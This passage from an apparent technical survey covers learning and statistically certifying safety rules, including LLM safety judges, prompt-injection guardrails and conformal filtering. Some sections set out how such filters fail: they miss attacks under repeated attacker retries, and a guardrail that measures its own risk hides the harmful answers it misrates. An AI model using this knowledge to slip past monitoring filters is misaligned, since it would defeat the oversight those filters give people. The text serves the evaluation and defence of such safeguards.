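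### The driving test

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on a simulated four-way junction. They generated demonstrations by optimising a driving controller for different destinations and preferences under the true constraints. These constraints covered speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road.

CoCoRL earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations, and every policy it found inside the hull respected the true limits. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in it, and the car then defaulted to waiting before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. Rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning usually prevented crashes but often led to speeding or following too closely.

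Four upper limits with floors at zero would form a box with 16 corners, but the 200 demonstrations do not test the bound for 16 corners because the assumption behind it fails. The drivers' rewards depended on destination, speed and heading, which were not among the learner's features.

Leaving those features out also made the task easier. CoCoRL could drive straight on after learning only from left and right turns, because its features did not record direction. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object that CoCoRL only replays mixtures of earlier behaviour and so may do badly on a new task. This is correct when the features record every place and action, since the hull then contains only such mixtures. With four well-chosen features the hull contains much more, but somebody has to know in advance that direction does not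 affect safety. Lindner and colleagues note that the method also works with all the features, but needs more demonstrations and more diverse ones.

### Exploring with a known reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints by comparing an expert with a learner that pursues the same reward. In the basic procedure that Liu and colleagues describe, the learner finds the best policy under its current constraints, forbids states that this policy visits and the expert does not, and repeats until it behaves like the expert. These methods usually assume the reward is known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour.

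*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) proves sample bounds for this problem, but the samples come from the learner's own exploration of the environment rather than from recorded demonstrations. At each step, the learner observes where its action leads and what the expert would have done in the same state. The theory also requires finitely many states and actions, and either a hard constraint or an expert who never acts at random.

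An action's advantage is the extra reward from taking it once and then following the expert. If an action has a positive advantage and the expert never takes it, it must break a constraint. To estimate advantages, the learner has to know both the environment and the expert's policy, which is why it explores. With S states and A actions, the number of samples sufficient for their first algorithm, BEAR, is of order

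σ²SA / ((1−γ)²ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is an error in expected discounted cost. For γ close to one, σ = γC(R(3+γ)/m + 1 − γ)/(1−γ)², where C and R are the largest cost and reward per step and m is the smallest nonzero advantage in absolute value.

For a grid of 100 cells with five actions, with C, R, m and ε all equal to one and γ = 0.9, the expression gives about 6.5 billion samples. Raising γ to 0.99, so that the learner looks about ten times as far ahead, multiplies this by 1.2 million. Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, so the problem itself may need fewer samples. Their second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal. Its bound is never of a higher order than BEAR's, and it needed the fewest samples to learn of the six strategies they compared on four grids.

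The guarantee is that every cost function that would explain the expert's behaviour has a close match among the learned ones, and every learned one has a close match among those explanations. Yue and colleagues include only the fewest prohibitions needed to explain the expert, so a forbidden place that offers no extra reward remains allowed. For this reason, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones on two of their four grids. If a new reward made one of these undetected places attractive, the learner would enter it. More samples of the old task cannot prevent this false-safe error.

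Exploration can also be dangerous, so BEAR and PCSE are both easier to justify in a simulator than on a road. BEAR explores where its estimates are most uncertain and does not limit cost while it learns. PCSE keeps the estimated cost close to the permitted level, but early estimates may be wrong.

### Pooling several tasks

When the demonstrations cover only one task, the constraint that best separates the expert's behaviour from higher-reward behaviour may forbid everything the expert did not do. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by using demonstrations from several tasks with different known rewards but the same constraints. Their algorithm searches for a high-reward policy for each task under the current constraint, and for a constraint that the experts respect on every task and the learned policies violate as much as possible.

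The experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the robot could pass through the walls but was penalised for doing so. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Pooling the data from all ten tasks recovered approximately the right walls.

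Kim and colleagues write that they "ignore all finite-sample issues", but they give a sufficient number of tasks for a finite class of constraints. For |F| candidate constraints and runs of T steps, this number is of order ln(|F|/δ)(2T)²/ε², where ε is the error, over a whole run, in each candidate's estimated average cost relative to the experts. With about a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and an error of 0.1 per step, this is about 6,700 tasks, before multiplying by an unstated constant factor. The calculation treats the expert's average cost on each task as exactly known, so it doesn't give the number of demonstrations needed per task or in total.

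The guarantee compares the learned policies with the experts on average over tasks, so good behaviour on most tasks can mask a large violation on one. Identifying the constraint itself is much more demanding. Kim and colleagues' condition for this requires one expert policy for each combination of state and action. Every policy must be optimal and exactly at the constraint limit, and none can be a mixture of the others. The grid of 100 cells and five actions would therefore require 500 different expert policies.

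## Refining an existing set of rules with new examples

Most organisations that want better safety rules already have some. Suppose the company enforces a list of 20 prohibitions, and staff complain that it blocks harmless messages. The company can use new examples to find prohibitions that are wrong. This takes fewer examples than learning the rules from scratch if most of the list is right.

### Loosening and tightening

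Safe examples can justify loosening a set of rules but never tightening them. If a safe message breaks a prohibition, it refutes that prohibition, so Valiant's learner deletes the prohibition. A safe message that breaks no prohibition doesn't confirm any of them, because every looser set of rules would allow it too. Tightening the rules requires either an unsafe example that they allow or a default towards strictness, which keeps a prohibition in force until a safe example refutes it.

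Unsafe examples are also harder to interpret than safe ones. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (2020) describes QuAcq2, an algorithm that learns constraints from a user's judgements of examples. If the user accepts an example, QuAcq2 deletes every candidate constraint that rejects it. If the user rejects the example, at least one true constraint forbids it, but the answer does not show which. The user then judges parts of the example until QuAcq2 finds the variables involved. If the example were an unsafe message with a customer name, a price and an attachment, a labeller would judge versions with some of these removed.

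Safe examples can still suggest a new constraint. In *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025), the first phase looks for patterns in a small set of safe examples. If certain variables add up to 15 in every example, "the sum must be 15" becomes a candidate constraint, which later queries can refute. Many such patterns are coincidences. If 1,000 unrelated patterns each hold in half of all safe cases, about 31 will hold in every one of five random safe examples.

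### One round on the prohibition list

The company draws a random sample of safe messages, including any that the current list would block. If the filter removed those before a labeller saw them, none of the safe examples would break a prohibition, and the list would appear faultless even if it blocked many safe messages.

Suppose 12 messages in the sample break "no unreleased prices", because retail partners receive prices early, and three break "no attachments". The company drops both prohibitions and keeps the other 18. If the original 20 included every true prohibition and the labels are correct, using the shorter list still causes no false-safe errors.

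Later, someone reports an unsafe message that breaks none of the 18 remaining prohibitions. The other two were dropped because safe messages broke them, so the original list must have been missing a correct prohibition. The missing rule may be a narrower version of a dropped one, such as "no unreleased prices except to retail partners".

A labeller can help find a feature that makes a message unsafe by comparing the message with a similar safe one. *New Revision Algorithms*, by Goldsmith, Sloan and colleagues, does this with a binary search. If the two messages differ in 16 yes-or-no features, the labeller judges a version with half of those features changed. The search then repeats with that version and whichever of the two messages has the opposite label. Four answers identify a feature that changes the label on its own, at least in that message. The intermediate messages have to make enough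 sense for someone to judge them.

### Why refinement can need fewer examples

If at most two of the 20 prohibitions are wrong, and the company may only drop prohibitions, there is one way to drop none, 20 ways to drop one and 190 ways to drop two. That leaves 211 possible lists instead of 1,048,576. With ε = 0.01 as a share of safe cases and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound falls from 1,686 safe examples to

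(ln 211 + ln 20) / 0.01 = 834.8,

or 835. The saving is larger for longer lists. With 1,000 prohibitions, of which at most two are wrong, 1,612 examples are enough, compared with 69,615 for learning the list afresh.

If the company enforces only some of the 20 candidate prohibitions and may make up to two changes, each dropping or adding one prohibition, there are again 211 possible lists. The bound is still 835 examples, but ε is now a share of all cases. The examples must also include unsafe cases, because safe examples alone would never show that a prohibition needs adding.

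Goldsmith and colleagues define the revision distance as the smallest number of edits that turns the old rules into the true ones. They count questions to a labeller instead of random examples, and consider a method efficient if the number of questions grows polynomially with this distance and no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of variables. For one class of if-then rules, their method needs on the order of d·m³·ln n questions, where d is the distance, m the number of rules and n the number of variables. With 20 rules, the m³ factor alone is 8,000. For some questions, the labeller must also judge whether the whole rule set is correct and give a counterexample if it is not, which few labellers could do.

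*Theory Revision with Queries* reports that deletions are generally easier to handle than additions, and it gives efficient methods that revise if-then rules only by deleting conditions or whole rules. Even these methods can tighten the constraints. For example, deleting the last five words of "No customer names in messages to outside addresses" makes the rule stricter, because it then bans customer names everywhere. A safe example can justify removing a prohibition, but not removing a condition that limits it.

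The bound of 835 depends on at most two prohibitions being wrong, so it no longer applies if safe messages refute a third.

### Giving some rule sets more weight

Instead of excluding the less likely lists, one can give each list h a prior weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most one. The sufficient number of examples then depends on the list that the learner ends up with:

m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

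*A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers* (2021) attributes this bound to McAllester (1998) and gives a short proof. Each list h gets a share P(h)δ of the failure probability. Under the formula, a bad list's chance of fitting all m examples is at most its share, and the shares add up to at most δ. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the formula becomes the ordinary finite-class bound when all lists have equal weight.

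The table compares four choices of weights for the 20 prohibitions at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The third treats each prohibition as having an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The fourth gives half the weight to the 211 lists and spreads the other half over all the lists.

| Prohibitions dropped | Equal weight on all lists | Equal weight on the 211 lists | 5% chance that each is wrong | Half on the 211, half on all |
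|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,686 | 835 | 403 | 905 |
| 2 | 1,686 | 835 | 992 | 905 |
| 3 | 1,686 | no guarantee | 1,286 | 1,756 |
| 5 | 1,686 | no guarantee | 1,875 | 1,756 |
| 10 | 1,686 | no guarantee | 3,347 | 1,756 |

The guarantee holds whether or not the weights reflect real probabilities, but weights that favour the wrong lists raise the number of examples needed. The split in the last column adds 70 examples if the company is right that at most two prohibitions are wrong. In return, if the company is mistaken, the split needs only 70 more examples than learning the rules from scratch.

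Nobody knows in advance how many prohibitions the data will refute, so in practice the company fixes the sample size and then works out the tolerance. With 835 examples and the 5% weights, the list forbids at most 1.5% of safe cases if three prohibitions are dropped, and at most 4.0% if ten are dropped.

The weights must be fixed before anyone sees the examples, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) stresses. Otherwise, the company could find a list that fits the sample, give it a weight of one and claim that 300 examples were enough, as if it had chosen that list in advance.

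A company may also keep a prohibition that it knows stops some safe messages. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) gives a weighted bound for rules that make some mistakes on the sample. If one of the 211 lists forbids 1% of the sampled safe messages, about 3,340 examples are enough to show that it forbids at most 2% of all safe messages. Only 418 are needed if it forbids none of the sampled messages.

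### Models with continuous parameters

A model with continuous parameters has infinitely many settings, so a smooth prior gives each one a weight of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by comparing two probability distributions over settings: P, fixed in advance around the starting model, and Q, centred on the adjusted one. They replace the term ln(1/P(h)), which would be infinite here, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's.

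If both distributions are bell curves of width s in every parameter, the divergence is the sum of the squared parameter changes divided by 2s². Moving one parameter by 3s adds 4.5 to the divergence, about the same as choosing one of 90 equally weighted rule sets, and leaving a million other parameters unchanged adds nothing.

*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* proves a bound in which the gap between sample error and true error depends on

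(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√m)) / m.

This bound limits the average error of models drawn at random from Q, which is inconvenient for a company that wants to use one fixed model. Rounding the parameters to a finite number of values solves this, because a single model can then have positive prior weight. For a single model, the divergence is again ln(1/P(h)), as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out. The bound is still somewhat looser than the direct calculation, because it includes the term ln(2√m)/m, which *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) identifies. This term raises the number of examples needed for the 211 lists from 835 to about 1,260.

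### Certified language-model judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied this to language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They started from five existing judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard. They adapted each judge to four labelled data sets and used the same examples to calculate a bound on its error, at δ = 0.05.

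Each adaptation leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adaptor. Lamb and colleagues round the adaptor's parameters, compress the result into a string of bits and give shorter strings more prior weight. Each extra bit halves that weight, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the complexity penalty. The original model adds nothing to the penalty because it is fixed before the sample is drawn.

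The standard adaptor, LoRA, takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to store on the largest data set. Even the smallest of these is about 555,000 nats, so certifying an error of 10% would take about 5.5 million examples with no mistakes on any of them. The paper's own version, LoRA-GT, trains as few as one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, two bits per number and one 16-bit scale shared by all layers come to 80 bits, plus a little bookkeeping, compared with 576 bits if every layer had its own scale. The 80 bits are about 55 nats, which is 7% of the number of examples in the smallest data set (792) and 0.02% of the number in the largest (300,567).

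The table gives ranges over the five judges, with error as a share of all cases.

| Data set | Examples used | LoRA-GT, certified error | LoRA-GT, test error | Ordinary LoRA, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

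The bound for ordinary LoRA was 100% in every case, although its test error was lower than LoRA-GT's, so a loose bound does not mean that a judge is bad. With enough examples, the bound for LoRA-GT comes within about two percentage points of its test error, and the size of the original model matters much less than the length of the adaptor. More compression helps only up to a point. Two bits per number gave better average bounds on the two small data sets, but four bits were better on the two large ones, where the extra bits loosen the bound only slightly and rounding errors matter more.

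A held-out test can give a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes with little data. In Lamb and colleagues' own comparison, it did so once they set aside about 10% of the examples on the two small data sets, or 1% on Aegis. On Egida, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge with ordinary LoRA misclassified 9.7% of 196 test cases. Their held-out formula gives a bound below 20% for this result, even after allowing for the choice among six versions of the adaptor, while the LoRA-GT certificate for the same judge is 36.0%. PAC-Bayes is most useful when a team cannot spare even a small test set.

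The certificate pools both kinds of error, which is a more serious limitation for safety. If half the cases are unsafe, a judge with a certified error of 16.9% could still allow up to 33.8% of them. The certificate is also valid only if the original judge never trained on the certification examples. These come from public data sets, and Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of any overlap.

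### Successive rounds of correction

All the bounds so far use the same examples to choose the rules and to certify them. This works because the possible corrections and their weights were fixed in advance. In practice, people read the messages that the filter wrongly stopped and invent a correction. The new rules fit those messages by design, so the fit is no evidence that the correction is good. A rule that lists each message as an exception would fit just as well.

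Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, study a way to learn from one sample without ignoring this problem. The procedure, called Pick-To-Learn, starts with an initial model and finds the example it handles worst. It adds that example to a separate set, retrains the model on this set, and repeats until the model makes no mistakes on the remaining examples. As with sample compression for the box, only the remaining examples count as evidence, and the bound also pays for the choice of the set. If k of m examples prompted corrections, the failure chance available for that particular set is

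δ × 6 / (π²(k+1)² C(m,k)).

With 1,686 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 1.2% if two examples prompted corrections, 3.9% if ten did and 13.3% if fifty did. These bounds apply only if a fixed procedure produces the rules from the chosen examples. If an editor makes further choices, the calculation has to include them.

Collecting fresh examples for each round is simpler. The company can then use everything it learned in earlier rounds to set the new weights, as long as it does so before looking at the new examples. However, if each of ten rounds has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 50%. To keep the total within δ = 5% over any number of rounds, the company can allow round t a failure chance of δ/(t(t+1)). The rounds then get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of δ, and these fractions never add up to more than one.

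Suppose each round starts with 20 prohibitions, of which at most two are wrong. The first round needs 905 examples, the fifth 1,175 and the tenth 1,305, for a total of 11,613 over ten rounds. If the company knows from the start that there will be ten rounds, it can give each one δ/10 and needs 1,066 examples per round, or 10,660 in total. Using the full δ in every round would take 8,350. Protecting all ten rounds therefore requires 28% more examples if the number of rounds is known in advance and 39% more if it isn't.

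The company doesn't need fresh samples for each round if it only drops prohibitions from the same original list of 20. The ten rounds are then a single run of Valiant's learner, and a planned total of 1,686 safe examples is enough for the final list.

### Exceptions that rest on one example

Over-refined rules contain many exceptions based on a single example, such as "no customer names, except in the March invoice to this customer". Removing one example and repeating the refinement shows how much this matters. If that example was the only reason for an exception, the exception disappears and the rules wrongly forbid the example. An exception supported by 20 similar messages would remain after one of them was removed.

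If 50 of 1,686 safe examples each require their own exception, the rules fit the sample perfectly, but their false-unsafe error on new messages is probably still about 3%. Campi and Garatti prove a more general version of this relationship. As the sample grows, their upper bound on the risk approaches the share of examples that determine the result. Under additional conditions, including that no single case has positive probability, a lower bound approaches the same share. Under those conditions, a large number of one-example exceptions is direct evidence of a high error rate.

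Such exceptions can also cause false-safe errors. Approving one invoice shows only that this invoice is safe, but an exception for all invoices allows many messages that nobody has checked. Unless a labeller has checked the wider exception against unsafe cases too, the company can keep the original prohibition and approve the single invoice by hand.

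## Testing a learned constraint set on fresh examples

A held-out test checks the rules on labelled cases that played no part in learning or choosing them. The VC dimension matters during learning because the learner might pick any of many rule sets, including a bad one that happens to fit the sample. The rules are fixed before the test, so only their error rate is unknown, and each random test case is like a toss of a coin that lands on "error" at that rate. The same number of test cases is therefore enough for a list of 20 prohibitions or a neural network with billions of parameters.

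### Tests without errors

If the rules err on more than a share ε of cases, they get m random test cases all right with probability below (1−ε)^m. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1−ε).

At δ = 0.05, the test needs 299 cases for a tolerance of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The finite-class bound for the prohibition list was 1,686 because it also covered the choice among a million lists, whereas this test checks only one finished list.

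Rules with a true error rate of 0.5% meet a 1% tolerance, but they have only a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without an error. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that the rules are bad.

### Tests that allow a few errors

A larger test can allow some errors. Suppose the rules make k errors on m cases. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability at least δ. The true error rate is at or below this bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

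Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the observed error rate. The table gives the number of test cases each bound requires for a tolerance of 1% at δ = 0.05.

| Errors in the test | Exact binomial bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 15,200 |
| 2 | 628 | about 15,400 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 16,000 |
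| 7 | 1,312 | about 16,300 |

The number of examples in the last row, 1,312, is the same as the number found for the box because both calculations use the same binomial sum. With 1,312 examples and up to seven errors allowed, rules with a true error rate of 0.5% pass about 66% of the time.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact bound is never larger than Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the greatest variance possible for a quantity between zero and one, but errors that occur 1% of the time vary much less. The two bounds almost agree when the error rate is near one half. With 500 errors in 1,000 cases, the exact bound is about 53% and Hoeffding's is about 54%.

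The tester has to fix the number of cases and the permitted errors in advance. Suppose a company plans to accept the rules if 299 cases produce no errors, but after finding one error it tests 174 more cases and accepts the rules if no second error appears. Allowing no errors in 299 cases, or at most one in 473, would be a valid 5% test on its own. When the company moves from the first test to the second in this way, rules with an error rate of 1% pass 7.6% of the time.

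### Safe and unsafe test cases

The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe cases that the rules allow, so only unsafe test cases can measure it. Safe test cases can reveal only false-unsafe errors, where the rules forbid something safe. To show with 95% confidence that the rules allow at most 1% of unsafe cases, a tester needs 299 random unsafe cases, and the rules must forbid all of them.

The closure can also be tested on fresh examples. Valiant's learner makes no false-safe errors if the candidates include every true prohibition, and a test on unsafe messages can check that assumption. If the learned list blocks every message in a random sample of 299 unsafe messages, we can be 95% confident that missing prohibitions cause it to allow at most 1% of unsafe messages. The sample must come from real use, because if the people who wrote the candidates also invent the test messages, most of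 the messages will break prohibitions they had already thought of.

Testing on a random mixture of cases does not avoid the problem. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe, rules that allow everything will pass a test of 299 random cases without a false-safe error 74% of the time. Passing shows only that unsafe cases allowed by the rules make up at most 1% of all cases, and that limit is ten times the actual share of unsafe cases.

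The amount of labelling needed therefore depends on how rare unsafe cases are. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. To find 299 phishing emails, the team would have to label about 29,900 random emails, which would take about 250 hours at 30 seconds each. If only 0.1% were phishing, it would take 2,500 hours. A test of the false-unsafe rate at the same tolerance needs about 300 labels in either case.

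Labelling only the emails that the filter allowed barely reduces the number of labels needed. If the filter misses 1% of phishing and phishing makes up 1% of emails, one email in 10,000 is a missed attack. To rule out a higher rate, the team would need to label about 30,000 allowed emails and find no attacks. The team could use a second detector to choose suspicious emails to label, but the sample would then contain too many attacks of the kinds that detectors recognise. Staged attacks take little work to label, but the measured rate applies only to attacks like them.

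### Choosing among several versions

Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its rules and keeps one that passes. If all 20 have error rates just above 1% and each faces its own 299 cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Testing each version at δ/20 brings that chance back to at most 5%. Each version must then get through ln(0.0025)/ln(0.99), or 597 cases after rounding up, without an error. All the versions can share the same 597 cases, because adding up the 20 chances of wrongly passing does not require the tests to be independent. With 400 versions, 895 cases are enough.

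The company can avoid the correction by using other data to choose one version, then testing only that one. If that version fails, the company needs fresh cases to test another.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, fixed-sequence testing. The company puts the versions in order before seeing the test cases, for example from strictest to loosest when it wants to limit false-safe errors. It then tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first that fails. It can accept a bad version only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. This method needs only 299 cases, but a poor order can leave good versions untested.

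System prompts, the standing instructions to a model, have no natural order of this kind. Jawad and colleagues studied guardrails in which a general-purpose language model labels each message "block" or "allow". Many commercial models return no numerical score to adjust, so only the system prompt can be tuned. The aim is to allow as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a target.

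The first procedure, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data. It then uses separate attacks to compute an exact binomial bound for each prompt, with a total failure chance of 10%. Among the prompts whose bounds meet the target, it picks the one that allows the most harmless messages. The second procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to earlier results. Because this could fit the prompts to the certification data, CRISP first computes a bound on the training data and checks it against the certification data. If the bound holds, the search receives only that confirmation. Otherwise, it receives a rounded estimate, and the failed check uses up part of the 10% failure chance.

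The table covers two judge models and two collections of prompt-injection attacks, which try to override a model's instructions. The certification sets contained 903 attacks from BIPIA and 149 from Deepset. The error rates come from separate test sets.

| Target for missed attacks | Settings where CPS found a prompt | Attacks missed, CPS | Attacks missed, CRISP | Harmless messages allowed, CRISP |
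|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 4 | 6% | 1–4% | 58–94% |
| 20% | 3 of 4 | 5–12% | 5–14% | 85–99% |
| 30% | 4 of 4 | 15–25% | 9–20% | 86–100% |

CRISP found a prompt in all 12 settings. For two further tasks, which screen a model's answers for leaked instructions or private data, the certification sets contained 140 and 889 violations. At a target of 30%, the chosen prompts missed 8% to 22% of violations in the test sets.

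Small certification sets explain part of CPS's difficulty. To meet the 10% target with 20 candidates and 149 attacks, a prompt may miss at most five attacks, or 3.4%. With BIPIA's 903 attacks, it may miss about 67, or 7.4%. CPS still returned no prompt for the judge gpt-5.4-mini at the 10% or 20% target on BIPIA, so the pool probably contained no prompt strict enough. Even the strictest target is loose for a safety filter. Meeting a 1% target would take at least 528 attacks with no misses. If 1% of messages are attacks, collecting 903 attacks would mean labelling about 90,000 messages.

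Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA. All 49 prompts it found for the 20% target and all 50 for the 30% target met their targets on the test data, although the guarantee allows about five failures in 50.

The certificate sets no minimum for the share of harmless messages that must be allowed. It covers single messages from the same source, so it does not cover an attacker who can try many variants. In a separate experiment, attackers had up to 100 tries at each of 30 attacks, and the CRISP prompt for the 10% target let through at most two of the 30 (7%). That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 20% at 95% confidence.

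### Calibrating a threshold

Many filters give each case a risk score and block those above a threshold. Each threshold is a different version of the rules, and Learn then Test chooses among them by running a statistical test on each. The null hypothesis is that the threshold's error rate exceeds the target, and the p-value is an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few errors if that were true. Testing the thresholds in a fixed sequence, or dividing δ among the tests, then gives a set of thresholds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all meet the target.

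The guarantee covers the whole set at once, so the user may pick any threshold in it, even by comparing them on the same calibration data. If the set is empty, the method returns no threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several limits at once, so a company can set one for false-safe errors and another for false-unsafe errors. A threshold must then pass both tests, one on unsafe cases and one on safe cases.

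Their method also works for losses between zero and one, such as the share of a document's confidential names that a filter fails to remove. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to these partial errors, so the method uses a p-value that combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with Bentkus's inequality. When no errors occur, it requires the same 299 cases as the zero-failure rule.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

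Conformal risk control, a method from a 2024 paper of the same name, gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer examples. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the highest risk score among N safe messages. A new safe message is blocked only if it scores higher than all of them. Each of the N + 1 messages is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of blocking the new one is at most 1/(N + 1). With 99 safe messages, that is at most 1%.

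In general, the rule picks the most useful threshold for which

(number of calibration errors + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ target.

If errors can be partial, the rule adds up their sizes. It requires that moving the threshold in one direction never increases the error on any case.

That 1% is an average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The threshold blocks more than a share ε of safe messages exactly when none of the N calibration messages is among the highest-scoring share ε of safe messages, which has probability (1−ε)^N. With 99 messages, 37% of calibration sets lead to a false-unsafe rate above 1%, and 5% lead to one above 3%. Reducing that 37% to 5% takes 299 messages, as before.

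More data reduces the variation between calibration sets, but the average rule's guarantee still holds only on average. With 2,000 safe messages and a target of 1%, the rule permits 19 of them to score above the threshold. Almost half of all calibration sets then produce a threshold that more than 1% of new safe messages exceed, though usually by only a few tenths of a percentage point. To keep the rate within 1% with 95% probability, at most 12 calibration messages may score above the threshold. This high-probability guarantee is the relevant one for a company that calibrates once and uses the result for a year, because it has only one calibration set.

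The two kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) samples several answers to a question and then filters out doubtful ones. It uses the exact binomial bound to set the number of answers and conformal risk control to set the filter. Wang and colleagues state that the combined limit on the chance of losing every correct answer holds with probability 1 − δ, but the filter's part holds only on average. For OpenChat-3.5 on one dataset, the combined limit was 9.75% and the error rate was 8.9% ± 1.3 points, so some individual runs probably exceeded the limit.

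ConformalGuard uses the average rule to decide when an email filter should act. Bista and colleagues calibrated three classifiers on the same 2,000 legitimate emails, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate email. The table compares the result with thresholds tuned the usual way on a validation set.

| Classifier | Legitimate emails flagged, ordinary and conformal | Phishing and spam missed, ordinary and conformal |
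|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8%, 0.6% | 0.4%, 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0%, 0.8% | 6.2%, 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5%, 0.1% | 11.3%, 43.6% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target. The figures in the last column have no guarantee because the calibration set contained only safe examples. GPT-4o missed so much phishing and spam because it returned only ten different scores. One threshold flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails, and the next flagged 0.1%. Averaging three runs of the model produced 105 different scores and lowered the share of phishing and spam missed to 26.8%, while the filter flagged 0.5% of legitimate emails.

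Bista and colleagues also recalibrated BERT with random subsets of the 2,000 emails. With 100 emails, the share of legitimate email flagged averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points, so some subsets gave rates above the target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

### When another model supplies the labels

Because human labels are expensive, researchers may let a second model judge the test cases. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this in a filter that checks a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. A guardrail model scores the risk of each claim as it is completed. If the risk is too high, the system deletes the claim and tries again from the end of the last accepted one. Kang and colleagues then use the methods of Learn then Test to certify settings of this filter.

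They set a target of 10% average risk, and the measured risk stayed below it in every setting they plotted, with two Llama models and two collections of harmful requests. They do not report the number of calibration examples or the failure chance, so readers cannot check how much evidence supports the certificate. The proof bounds only the average risk, although the theorem reads like a limit on the risk of each answer.

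The larger gap is in the definition of risk, which is the guardrail's estimate that an answer is unsafe. A harmful answer that the guardrail rates as safe adds almost nothing to the measured risk, and filtering can make such answers more common. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their basic procedure leaves the relative frequencies of the accepted answers unchanged. Suppose that, for some kind of request, 60% of a model's answers are harmful and flagged, 2% are harmful but unflagged, and 38% are harmless. Filtering raises the share of unflagged harmful answers from 2% to 5% (2 in 40). The total share of harmful answers falls from 62% to 5%, but a guardrail that gives only yes-or-no verdicts would put the remaining risk at zero.

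People can measure the remaining harm without trusting the guardrail by labelling a random sample of the answers it releases. If a random sample of 299 contains no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of released answers are harmful.

### Targets that calibration cannot reach

A threshold can only select among a model's outputs, so some targets are out of reach however much calibration data there is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the limit for systems that may decline to answer. Let μ be the error rate when the system always answers and α the largest permitted error rate among the answers it gives. If it answers a share p of questions, the errors it makes there come to at most αp of all questions. Declining can remove at most 1 − p more. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the system must decline at least

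(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. A model with an error rate of 24% and a target of 10% must decline at least 15.6% of questions, even with a perfect confidence score. Real scores confuse right and wrong answers, so the actual share is usually higher.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The calibration sets held between 240 and about 2,170 examples, the targets ranged from 5% to 20%, and the failure chance was 10%. Kotte certified 51 combinations using Hoeffding's inequality and 80 using a method that treats the calibration cases as a series of bets that the error rate is below the target, and grants a certificate once the winnings are large enough. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data. The other 636 combinations got no certificate, mostly because the models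 made too many errors. On the hardest dataset, the average error rate was 80%, so a 10% target would have required declining at least 78% of questions. The certificates also depended on the source of the questions, and 14 of 16 runs missed a 10% target when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another.

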